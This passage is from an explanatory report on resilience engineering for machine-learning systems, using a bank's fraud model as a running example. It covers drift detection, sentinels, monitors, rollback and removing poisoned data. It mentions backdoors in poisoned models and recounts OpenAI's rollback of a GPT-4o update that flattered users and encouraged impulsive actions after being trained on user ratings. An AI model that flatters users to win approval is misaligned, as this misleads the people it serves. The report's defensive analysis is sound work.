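The bank could apply non-persistence to the training data instead. If it trains each version from scratch on the last 90 days of payments, a poisoned example loses its influence after 90 days, even if no one finds it. But by spring, the model would also no longer reflect last December's gift-buying.

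### Sentinels

Researchers at Virginia Tech and Stevens Institute of Technology have developed the sentinel pattern, which is more specific than the techniques described so far. A sentinel is a process that watches for symptoms of lost function. When it finds them, it reconfigures the system with alternative hardware or software so the mission can continue. SERC (2019) gives the example of a surveillance drone. The designers first named a nightmare scenario, an attack on the drone's satellite navigation. They then had the system compare two GPS receivers and, if the two disagreed, switch to another operating mode, which in this case meant ending the mission.

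*Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (McDermott, Beling and Clifford, 2025) shows where sentinels fit in a design. Engineers can make each loss scenario less likely and support this with an assurance case, a structured argument or proof that the protection works. They can also reduce the consequences with a sentinel and a resilient mode, the configuration to which the system switches. The argument for a sentinel is stronger when the component is learned, because a proof is hard to produce for a component whose behaviour nobody wrote down. A sentinel needs only a sign that the model has failed and can work without an explanation of why.

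That sign is easier to get where two instruments can measure the same quantity at once, as they often can in vehicles, weapons and other physical systems. Beling says that sentinels are used mostly in such systems. The comparison depends on the instruments having independent errors, and a false signal that reached both GPS receivers could cause the same error in both. At the bank, loss of function can't be detected directly until labels arrive, so detection is the weak point of the pattern there, because a sentinel would have to rely on indirect signs such as complaints.

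The sentinel should also be simpler than the model it monitors, and separate from it. A sentinel trained on the same payments could miss the same new fraud. Because thieves may forge the warning signs it looks for, the bank must be able to tolerate entering the resilient mode by mistake.

McDermott and colleagues state that sentinels have provided protection in real-world cases. Their listed applications include a surveillance drone, a pipeline and wind farms, so the evidence is stronger for physical systems than for a fraud model. According to the IEEE Systems Council, the aim is a shared library of such patterns in SysML v2, a standard language for describing systems. Learned components might suit a library well because fraud filters and medical classifiers share problems such as drift and late labels, even though the systems around them have little in common.

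### Describing a system around an opaque part

A sentinel protects against one loss scenario at a time, so a designer also needs to see how an unreliable model affects everything that depends on it. *Model Based Resilience Engineering for Design and Assessment of Mission Critical Systems* (Van Bossuyt, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) uses model-based systems engineering, in which engineers maintain and analyse a linked description of the whole system. The paper treats AI as one of several kinds of "black box" component, whose vulnerabilities add to those of the physical and computer parts, and assesses resilience across the system's whole life. Its case study is a coastal patrol by uncrewed aircraft and boats.

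*Model Driven Engineering for Resilience of Systems*, from the same group, explains the motive. Some components are opaque because they are too complex for people to follow, and others because a supplier keeps them secret. Nobody can validate the reasoning of either kind, so "trust is forced". This makes it harder to follow NIST's privilege restriction, the principle that designers should trust no more than necessary.

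The method's main contribution for AI is to move the analysis from the component to the mission. Engineers who cannot determine why an aircraft's image classifier fails can still ask how the failure would affect the patrol and whether a boat could take over. STPA also extends the analysis beyond the component, but this method emphasizes the resilience of the design over its life. The patrol example shows how engineers can apply the method, but showing that the resulting design is more resilient would require comparing it with a patrol designed in the ordinary way.

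### Conflicts between techniques

NIST describes several ways in which protective techniques can interfere with one another. Diversity increases the number of component types that monitoring tools must handle, and segmentation limits the data those tools can collect. Non-persistence and dynamic positioning make it harder for an attacker to find a target, but also harder for defenders to know the state of their own system. Redundancy and diversity together resist attacks well but enlarge the attack surface. For example, a second fraud model brings a second training pipeline that thieves could poison.

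Learning creates additional conflicts between protective techniques. Deleting old training data limits how long a poisoned example lasts, but it also destroys evidence that investigators may need to trace the poisoning. Adding random variation to the model's decisions makes the model harder for thieves to probe, but it also makes it harder for the bank to tell a small fall in performance from noise.

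Other techniques depend on each other. Adaptive response requires monitoring or contextual awareness, because something has to trigger the response. If the bank bought a system that could switch quickly and automatically to its written rules, but had no usable warning signs, the system would never make the switch.

NIST concludes that no set of techniques is best on every count and asks engineers to choose based on the organisation's objectives, the type of system, what the organisation already owns, and how mature each option is. *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues) offers similar guidance. NIST also says that Revision 1 maps the approaches in detail to a single framework of attackers' methods, which helps designers identify the approaches that would hinder a given attack. This mapping does not help with drift, which often involves no attacker.

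Beling's method, which starts from the loss scenarios, suits learned components better because it also covers drift. Every mechanism adds expense or complexity, or reduces performance, so before choosing one the team can simulate how changes in detection and response times would affect the losses. The team can then use NIST's list to check for options it has overlooked.

*An Algorithmic Semantic Analysis of Cyber Security and Resilience Guidance* (Hilger, 2025) used text analysis to compare 37 cybersecurity frameworks and 12 other frameworks with ideas of resilience from fields such as ecology and disaster management. No single framework covered resilience over all the relevant periods and scales, and most neglected organisations and communities. Text analysis can show which subjects a framework covers, but not whether following it improves resilience.

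For the bank, signed model files, two-person approval of releases and a cap on labels from any one account are easy choices because they are all fairly cheap and none requires anyone to understand the model. The harder choice is between buying a second model and keeping the written rules ready with a sentinel.

The second model stops more frauds over a year than the rules do. If it catches half of what the first model misses, it stops 100 more frauds on every ordinary day, or about 36,500 a year. The rules stop 300 more than the failing model on each day the bank uses them, or 7,200 a year if the fraud method changes four times and each repair takes six days. But if both models miss the new method, together they catch 55% of fraud, and the bank requires 60% within a day. Only the rules meet that requirement, and only if the new method does not defeat them too. The second model may be a good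 purchase for ordinary days, but the bank cannot rely on it for protection against this disturbance.

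## Detecting degradation and finding its cause

After the thieves change their method, the bank has one day to get back above its floor. Its written rules can do that only if somebody notices the change, but a failing model gives few outward signs. It still answers "approve" or "block" for every payment within a fraction of a second. This is silent degradation, in which outputs arrive on time and in the right format but more of them are wrong.

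*The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a lender that expands into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time and every availability measure stays normal, but the scores become increasingly inaccurate for the new group. If the lender's resilience limits count only hours of outage, this decline doesn't breach them. The paper recommends monitoring the model's inputs and the calibration of its outputs (whether about 5% of applicants with a predicted 5% risk of default do default), and deciding in advance how much miscalibration counts as failure.

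The bank has made that decision by setting its floor at 60%, but it cannot measure its catch rate immediately. The catch rate is the number of frauds blocked divided by the total number of frauds, and the bank doesn't know the total until victims come forward.

### Warning signs that need no labels

The fastest checks examine each payment as it arrives, looking for a missing field, a date in the future or an unknown currency. They take milliseconds and are good at exposing a broken data feed, but they don't catch the thieves' payments, because the fields in those payments are all valid.

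Distribution tests compare a batch of inputs with past ones. Lenders often use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which works like this:

1. Take a reference set of past payments and divide one input, such as the amount, into ten ranges that each hold a tenth of the payments.
2. At the end of each day, find the share *a*ᵢ of that day's payments in each range *i*, and compare it with the reference share *e*ᵢ.
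3. Calculate PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ), which is 0 when the shares match and grows as they diverge.
4. Raise an alarm if the PSI is above 0.2, and repeat for every other input.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often drift alarms are false. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily batches from a dataset that never changed. The PSI test raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. Small batches cause false alarms because chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* when *n* records are divided into ten ranges. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold.

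The bank has the opposite problem. With a million payments a day, chance hardly affects the PSI, but only two payments in a thousand are fraudulent. If all 2,000 frauds moved from one range of amounts to another, the PSI would be about 0.00008.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is more sensitive. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if chance would produce a gap that large less than, say, 5% of the time. When the bank compares two days of a million payments each, a gap of about 0.0019 is enough to raise the alarm. The thieves' switch might be just large enough to trigger it, but any harmless change in two payments per thousand, such as extra restaurant bills on a sunny weekend, would trigger it too.

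Singh found that the KS test had the best balance of the five tests he compared. It raised less than one false alarm in 30 days and detected a large shift in one input on up to 90% of the days after it. These results need some caution because, at the 5% level, even a KS test of a single input should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, several times what he reports. He also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed table lists the same counts with and without it.

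The model's own uncertainty is another quick sign. The bank could watch for a rise in payments with middling fraud scores. But the National Academies' committee warns that models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data. If a fraudulent payment looks like honest spending, the model gives it a low score with high confidence, and this check misses it.

Disagreement with a second method is more informative if that method fails on different cases. If the bank's rules wrongly flag three honest payments in a thousand, they flag about 3,000 of them a day, along with 1,300 frauds. Normally the model approves nearly all of those honest payments and perhaps 130 of the frauds. After the thieves' switch, it approves 650 of the frauds, so disagreements rise by about a sixth. The bank could notice that rise, but a busy shopping day might have the same effect.

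Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, also use disagreement between models. They designed their alarm to respond only to input changes that reduce accuracy. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records, and report few false alarms under harmless changes.

### How well these signs predict a real loss

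No test of the inputs alone can detect every loss of accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews research showing that methods without labels can detect only changes in P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs. If thieves learn to imitate honest spending closely enough, P(*y*|*x*), the probability that a transaction with given features is fraudulent, changes while P(*x*) stays the same. Labels can reveal such a change, but the paper puts the delay for fraud labels at 30 to 180 days.

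*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows formally that two situations can have identical inputs but different correct answers, and that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. Guarantees are possible only if the engineer assumes something about how the world can change.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how importance weighting estimates a model's accuracy without new labels, under the common assumption that only the mix of inputs has changed. The method recalculates accuracy on old labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble today's. This works well if the bank's customers are simply buying more gifts. But if the thieves have a new method, the old labels don't reflect it, and the estimate can stay near 90% while the true catch rate is 50%.

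In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure. They built a simulator from a survey about mental health in the technology industry, then gradually changed the strength of chosen relationships between its variables. They report that this exposed classifier weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not detect. The result matches what the theory predicts, though it comes from one dataset and a simulated change.

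Some signals can improve as a model gets worse. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tracked eleven label-free signals while neural networks were trained to turn raw data into useful features. In some runs, the features were known to become less useful partway through. Eight of the eleven signals were better in those runs than in the runs without a decline, at every checkpoint after the decline began. These networks were still in training, so the figure may not apply to deployed models, but the result is still a good reason to test a signal on known failures before relying on it.

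Evidence for newer detectors often comes from simulations too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) applies statistical process control, a long-established way of monitoring factory output, to models that handle very large datasets and receive their labels late. False alarms are hard to limit in this setting. Tan reports promising results from numerical simulations.

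Anyone comparing detectors also needs to define a successful detection. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set period after the drift starts as a true detection, further alarms in that period as repeats, and all others as false. Since the bank has a day to recover, it should set the period at less than a day. A detector that always detects drift within a week might score well in a research paper and still be useless to the bank.

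### Counting caught frauds

Confirmed outcomes are the most reliable evidence of degradation, but they take the longest to arrive. If the bank waits 30 days for them, it misses an extra 800 frauds a day, or 24,000 in total.

Late labels can also be biased. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that they are an unbiased record of the past if neither the delay nor the choice of cases that get labels depends on the model's decision or the correct answer. But if the bank gets labels only for payments it approved, it won't learn how many honest payments it blocked, however long it waits.

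The bank can avoid both problems by investigating a sample of payments itself. Staff must choose the payments without regard to the model's decisions, and include blocked ones. Suppose they confirm 20 frauds this way and raise an alarm if the model caught 13 or fewer. If the model catches a share *p* of all fraud, then

P(alarm) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 13

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frauds out of 20. The chance of an alarm is about 94% when the catch rate is 50%, and about 0.2% when it is 90%. A bank that ran the test every day would get a false alarm about once in 14 months. Smaller falls take longer to detect. At a catch rate of 75%, the chance of an alarm is 21% on any one day and 81% over a week.

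Finding 20 frauds is difficult because only two in every thousand payments are fraudulent. Staff would have to review about 10,000 random payments, which at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours for a single test.

The written rules can shorten the search. Nearly a third of the payments they flag are fraudulent, so staff would find 20 frauds among about 66 flagged payments. The bank would first have to measure the model's normal catch rate on frauds that the rules flag, since some frauds are probably easy for both the rules and the model to catch. This sample also contains no fraud that the rules miss, so if the new fraud method defeats both the rules and the model, the test will not detect it. The bank therefore still needs to review some payments at random.

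Counting early complaints takes even less work. The catch rate can't be calculated from complaints, because they come from victims of frauds that the model missed. But if one victim in ten complains within a day, the daily count rises from about 20 to about 100 when the thieves switch tactics. The count could also rise because a newspaper has warned people to check their statements, or because thieves are filing false complaints.

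Before acting on an alarm, the bank should work out how likely it is to be genuine. If thieves change their method every 90 days on average, the odds of a change on any given day are 1 to 89. An alarm from the test of 20 frauds is almost 400 times as likely at a catch rate of 50% as at 90%, which raises the odds that a change has occurred to more than 4 to 1. By comparison, if a distribution test detects 90% of real changes but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary days, only about 17% of its alarms are genuine.

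Switching to the rules catches 300 more frauds a day if the alarm is genuine and 500 fewer if it is false. Switching therefore catches more fraud on average only if the alarm is at least 63% likely to be genuine, though a bank that cares greatly about staying above its floor might switch at a lower probability. It is sensible to use complaints and distribution tests to trigger an urgent audit, and to use the audit's result to decide whether to switch.

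### Telling causes apart

An audit can establish that the model is failing without establishing why. The bank can often find the cause by replaying recent payments with one thing changed at a time:

| Cause | What a replay would show | Effect of retraining on recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Older versions of the model also miss the recent frauds, but all versions still catch the old kinds | Helps, once the bank has labelled examples of the new method |
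| Poisoning | A version from before the false labels does better on recent payments | Teaches the next version the same false labels |
| Faulty sensor or data feed | The model answers correctly when staff correct the input values | Fits the model to wrong values |
| Software bug | The saved model gives different answers offline from those it gave in service | Leaves the bug in place and makes it harder to trace |

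Suppose a supplier starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros. A model retrained on those figures may work again for a while, but when the supplier corrects the mistake, every amount will look a hundred times too small. Even a harmless retraining wastes time. The bank's repair takes six days, and while the bank relies on the written rules it misses 500 extra frauds a day, so retraining for the wrong reason could add 3,000 missed frauds before the real repair begins.

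Replays won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the replayed payments contains the trigger. Causes can also overlap, and one can hide another. In *Meets Expectations*, Borth, Tiemann and Barbini give the example of a car's camera lens that wears out just as the weather improves for the season. The better weather makes pedestrians easier to detect, so the detection rate doesn't reveal the damage.

One approach to detecting degradation compares performance with what the conditions should allow. It uses a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The net covers rain, fog, scratches on the lens, image contrast, electronic noise and the neural network that detects pedestrians. Engineers enter what they have observed, and the net calculates which causes are most probable.

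In one example, the detection rate was too low even though the rain was light and the lens had no heavy scratches. The engineers knew that this neural network normally works when contrast is at least 20 on a scale of 100. The net's output indicated that more than half of the images were too noisy, so the likely cause was the lens or the signal processing. In another example, image quality could not explain the poor detection rate, so the fault lay with the neural network. Retraining could plausibly fix the second problem but is a poor remedy for the first.

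Borth and colleagues also evaluate the system without ground truth. A car that detects a pedestrian at 10 metres can use its own records to check whether it should have detected the same person at 20 metres. The check works only for people the car eventually detects. The probabilities came from simulated and annotated driving data, and the paper demonstrates the method on examples but does not measure how often its diagnoses are right.

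### Seven hazards on a printing line

In *FAIR*, a different project from FAIREST, Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025) measured diagnoses. They studied machines that print electronic circuits from a fine spray of ink. An AI system uses sensor readings to predict whether each circuit meets its specification. It runs on a central server and five small computers near the machines.

The researchers used 95 real samples to simulate five machines. They varied seven hazards: failed sensors, noise, a change in the distribution of the inputs, an imbalance between good and bad circuits, a defective model that gives the same answer to everything, failed computers, and blocked communication. Noise had two levels and the other hazards had three, so there were 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 combinations. Each combination had five prediction tasks, at most two of which involved a hazard, for a total of 7,290 tasks.

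For every task, the diagnostic model received the prediction system's accuracy scores and a record of processor use, temperature, memory and network traffic. It compressed both kinds of data, then used a separate part of the network for each hazard, called an "attention head", to learn which measurements matter for that hazard. The researchers scored the model with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were right with the share of real hazards it found.

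| Hazard | FAIR's diagnostic model | Random forest (a standard method) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensors | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Changed inputs | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Imbalance of good and bad circuits | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Defective model | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The separate heads helped, since a single-head version scored only 0.71 on imbalance and 0.76 on the defective model. For failed computers and blocked communication, the researchers used only standard methods, which scored around 0.9. Those hazards are easy to notice because they stop a task from finishing.

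Noise was the hardest to diagnose, which is worrying because deteriorating sensors are a common fault. A bigger limitation is that the diagnostic model needs a measure of how accurate each batch of predictions was. A factory can check its predictions soon after printing circuits by measuring their electrical resistance, but the bank would have to wait 30 days to check its own. FAIR therefore helps explain a fall in accuracy that somebody can already measure, but does little for silent degradation. It was also trained on labelled examples of seven known hazards, so it has no category for a new one.

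Zeng and colleagues also demonstrated two repairs. In one, they replaced a machine's faulty data with data from a similar machine, and the performance score recovered to 82% of its earlier level. It isn't clear how this helps the first machine, whose circuits still need inspecting.

*Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025), a follow-up on the same test system, points out that hazard experiments deliberately fill the data with extreme values. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a few such values can distort its estimate of how much harm each hazard does. The paper's method refits the regression repeatedly, giving less weight to points far from the current fit. Engineers who use it should still examine those points, because they may be the failures under study.

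### Three bugs that looked like one decline

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of silent degradation in a widely used product. In August 2025, users of Claude, the company's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company eventually found three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models:

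| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code, from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates) | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration in Haiku 3.5, and possibly in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

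The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests were likely to go to the wrong kind of server too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

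Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but none of this exposed the problem. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem was hard to detect in its early stage. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance moves its score by up to about 2.5 points either way. If 0.8% of requests failed completely, the score would fall by only 0.64 points.

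Diagnosis was slow because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

Engineers told the causes apart by the details of each failure. Stray foreign characters pointed to an error in how the servers generated text, and engineers undid the configuration change behind it. For the compiler bug, they wrote a small program that gave wrong results on the specialised chips but correct ones on ordinary processors. That bug was especially hard to find because its appearance depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they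 had fixed the underlying problem. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still updating its account of which models were affected late in the incident. On 12 September it recorded that one of the faults also affected Opus 3, and ten minutes later it announced that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations for each.

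Retraining would not have fixed any of these faults, because the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026. Three product changes, on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, affected different groups of users and together looked like a broad decline. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one told the model to write less. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments helped conceal the deletion bug, which took more than a week to trace. To investigate the instruction to write less, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one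 at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code more often without studying it first. The company's account does not confirm all her claims, but her measure needed no labels and came from real work, where the faults occurred, rather than from a benchmark.

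## Falling back, restoring and relearning

Once an audit shows that the bank's model is failing, the bank must respond, often before it knows the cause. A sensible response has up to five steps: contain the damage, fall back on another way of doing the task, restore whatever a change has broken, relearn what the model now gets wrong, and return the model to service. The early steps are quick and crude, and they give engineers time for the slower ones. Anthropic, for example, fixed its August 2025 faults by changing its software, without any relearning. The bank has no software change to undo, because the failure began when the thieves changed their behavior.

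Containment keeps the harm from growing while people investigate. The bank should pause its weekly retraining, in case the newest data is poisoned, and save a copy of the current model and data as evidence. It can also hold large transfers for an hour or two, since a short delay harms an honest customer much less than a refusal does.

### Handing control to a simpler system

In aircraft and robots, a fallback may have to take over within a fraction of a second, so engineers automate it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial, describes a filter that sits between the main controller and the machine, monitors the machine's state, and intervenes when necessary. Engineers design the filter separately from the controller, which is useful because methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

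The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The safe controller doesn't need to do everything the high-performance one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. For example, a drone's learned controller might fly a delivery route while its safe controller can only land the drone.

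*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives a rule for switching controllers. Engineers first work out a region of states in which the machine is safe and stable, and in which the safe controller can always keep it. In every control period, the monitor predicts the machine's state one step ahead if the learned controller stays in charge. If that state lies outside the region, the safe controller takes over immediately.

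Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 26 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car will be 24 metres from the obstacle at the next check, so the monitor has to hand over now. If it hands over one check later, the car hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second.

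Engineers can rely on this rule without proving anything about how the neural network works, but they have to prove that the safe controller can keep the machine inside the region, starting from any state in it. They also have to show that the monitor's predictions are accurate enough, that the handover finishes in time, and that switching back and forth doesn't make the machine unstable.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies finding the region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. If engineers draw the region too large, the monitor switches too late. If they draw it too small, the monitor keeps interrupting a controller that is working correctly, which can itself be dangerous, since a needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause an accident.

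The 2021 tutorial also describes a filter that changes the learned controller's command only gradually, subject to the safety limits. This suits steering and braking but is less useful to a bank, which must either approve a payment or stop it.

### When the guard depends on AI too

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general case for guarding AI with simpler systems. In critical industries, engineers may have to show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish that, so they also need a thorough understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the learned component as little as possible. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to justify confidence in the component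 itself through careful training and testing.

Their argument works best when the guard has its own source of information. An ordinary navigation system can detect when an AI-controlled aircraft has left its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because checking whether a manoeuvre is safe needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a learned component. If those positions are wrong, the check is useless.

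A cruder guard might use conventional software to detect an imminent collision and brake. Bloomfield and Rushby object that forward collisions are only one hazard among many. The main controller would also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to set off the guard. They mention the counterargument that a car has very few emergency responses, so the guard may not need to know exactly what is going wrong. Another option is to change the task, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

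They conclude that systems like self-driving cars need both perspectives. That seems right, and it means a fallback doesn't remove the need to improve the model. The bank's situation is more like the car's than the aircraft's, because no instrument can detect fraud at the time of a payment.

### FAME's monitor for silent failures

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which applies runtime assurance to learned perception. Safety engineers write each requirement as a formula about how measurements may change over time, and a tool turns the formula into a small program that checks the learned component's inputs and outputs against it. If the program detects a violation, the system stops safely, switches to a backup, or continues in a reduced way, such as driving more slowly.

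Yang and Wang tested the monitor on a simulated car with a neural network that detects pedestrians. They required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed to meet this requirement in 31 without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs and used less than 0.1% of the network's processing time.

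These are good results from a small test. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one needless intervention in every 28 runs. They also identified the network's failures using the same rule that the monitor enforces, so a high score is not very surprising.

In the two missed failures, the network confidently mistook a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against this mistake, but their rule depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian, which a car in traffic can't check without a second source of information. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty.

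Detection also has to leave time for the response. The car in the braking example would cross the 30-metre zone in 1.5 seconds and needs 25 metres to stop, so the alarm would have to come within a quarter of a second of the car entering the zone. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether the alarm would come that soon.

For finance, Yang and Wang suggest limiting the risk that an automated trader may take on in any five minutes. The bank could set a similar limit on payments to newly opened accounts.

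### What the bank's fallback costs honest customers

The bank's requirement lets it wrongly block no more than two honest payments in a thousand, or about 2,000 a day. If the written rules block three in a thousand, the fallback that keeps the bank above its floor breaks this limit. The bank can compare its options after the thieves' switch:

| What decides | Frauds caught per day | Honest payments blocked per day |
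|---|---|---|
| The failing model | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| The written rules | 1,300 | About 3,000 |
| Either one can block a payment | 1,650 | Nearly 4,000 |

Replacing the model with the rules blocks nearly seven more legitimate payments for each extra fraud stopped, so it is worthwhile only if a fraud does at least about seven times as much harm as a wrongly blocked payment. Keeping the model and adding the rules blocks fewer than five more legitimate payments for each extra fraud stopped. A bank can easily combine the two systems' outputs when checking a payment, unlike a car, which can follow only one controller at a time.

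Both fallbacks still break the limit. The model already blocks about 1,000 honest payments, so the bank can block about 1,000 more. It must catch 200 more frauds a day to reach its minimum, and about 270 more to stay within its limit of 4,000 extra missed frauds, assuming that it notices the problem after one day and takes six more to repair the model. The full set of rules catches 650 more frauds but also blocks about 3,000 more honest payments. The bank therefore needs a subset of the rules that catches about 40% of those extra frauds while blocking only a third as many extra honest payments. It can look for the most accurate rules in advance by running all of them alongside the model without letting them block payments.

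This combination works when the model misses fraud but is otherwise sound. If poisoning has taught the model to block honest customers, the bank has to take it out of service completely. The complaints should help the bank tell the two cases apart, since customers will report stolen money in the first case and refused payments in the second.

### Rolling back, and what to save

Rollback returns a model, its data or its settings to an earlier saved version. It works well when the new version is at fault and the old one still suits current conditions. The saved file of parameters is rarely enough, so the bank should keep several other things with each version:

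- the code that prepares the inputs, and the versions of the software it depends on
- the threshold above which a fraud score blocks a payment, and any other settings
- components that work only as a matching set, such as a document index and the model that produced its numbers
- the training data and labels, with the date on which each label arrived
- the test results, so that staff know how good the old version was

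The bank also has to check that an old version can still read today's data. If a supplier has since changed a field from euros to cents, restoring last month's model without last month's conversion code would create a new fault.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about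 tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April.

OpenAI responded in a good order, first making a quick change to contain the harm and then restoring the old version more slowly. The old version was still available, and the world had hardly changed in four days, but the rollback took a day because OpenAI had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. An organisation that promises to recover within a day should time a rehearsal before relying on rollback.

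Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on these results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

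The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's user trials also used such ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the trial because of that fault. OpenAI also believes that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely.

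### Retraining and removing poison

Rollback can't help the bank with the thieves' new method, so the bank has to collect new examples and retrain.

If the cause is poisoning, deleting the false examples from the database doesn't remove their influence from the model. The most reliable fix is to return to a version from before the poisoning, or start from scratch, and retrain without the false examples. Training the poisoned model further on good data takes less computation, but it can leave a backdoor intact because none of the good examples contain the trigger. The bank also has to correct any false labels that the poisoned model's own decisions produced.

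Retraining a very large model can be expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "machine unlearning" methods, which adjust a model's parameters to cancel the effect of chosen training examples. Verifying that none of that effect remains is difficult, so a bank that can afford to retrain the model from scratch without those examples should prefer to do so.

Continual learning updates an existing model as data arrives, which makes recovery faster but brings two risks. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old skills. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things after long training on changing data. An engineer can check for loss of plasticity by testing whether a fresh network learns the latest data better than the old one does. A bank that trains every version from scratch avoids this problem, and its model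 loses only what the training data no longer contains.

### A second fall after the repair

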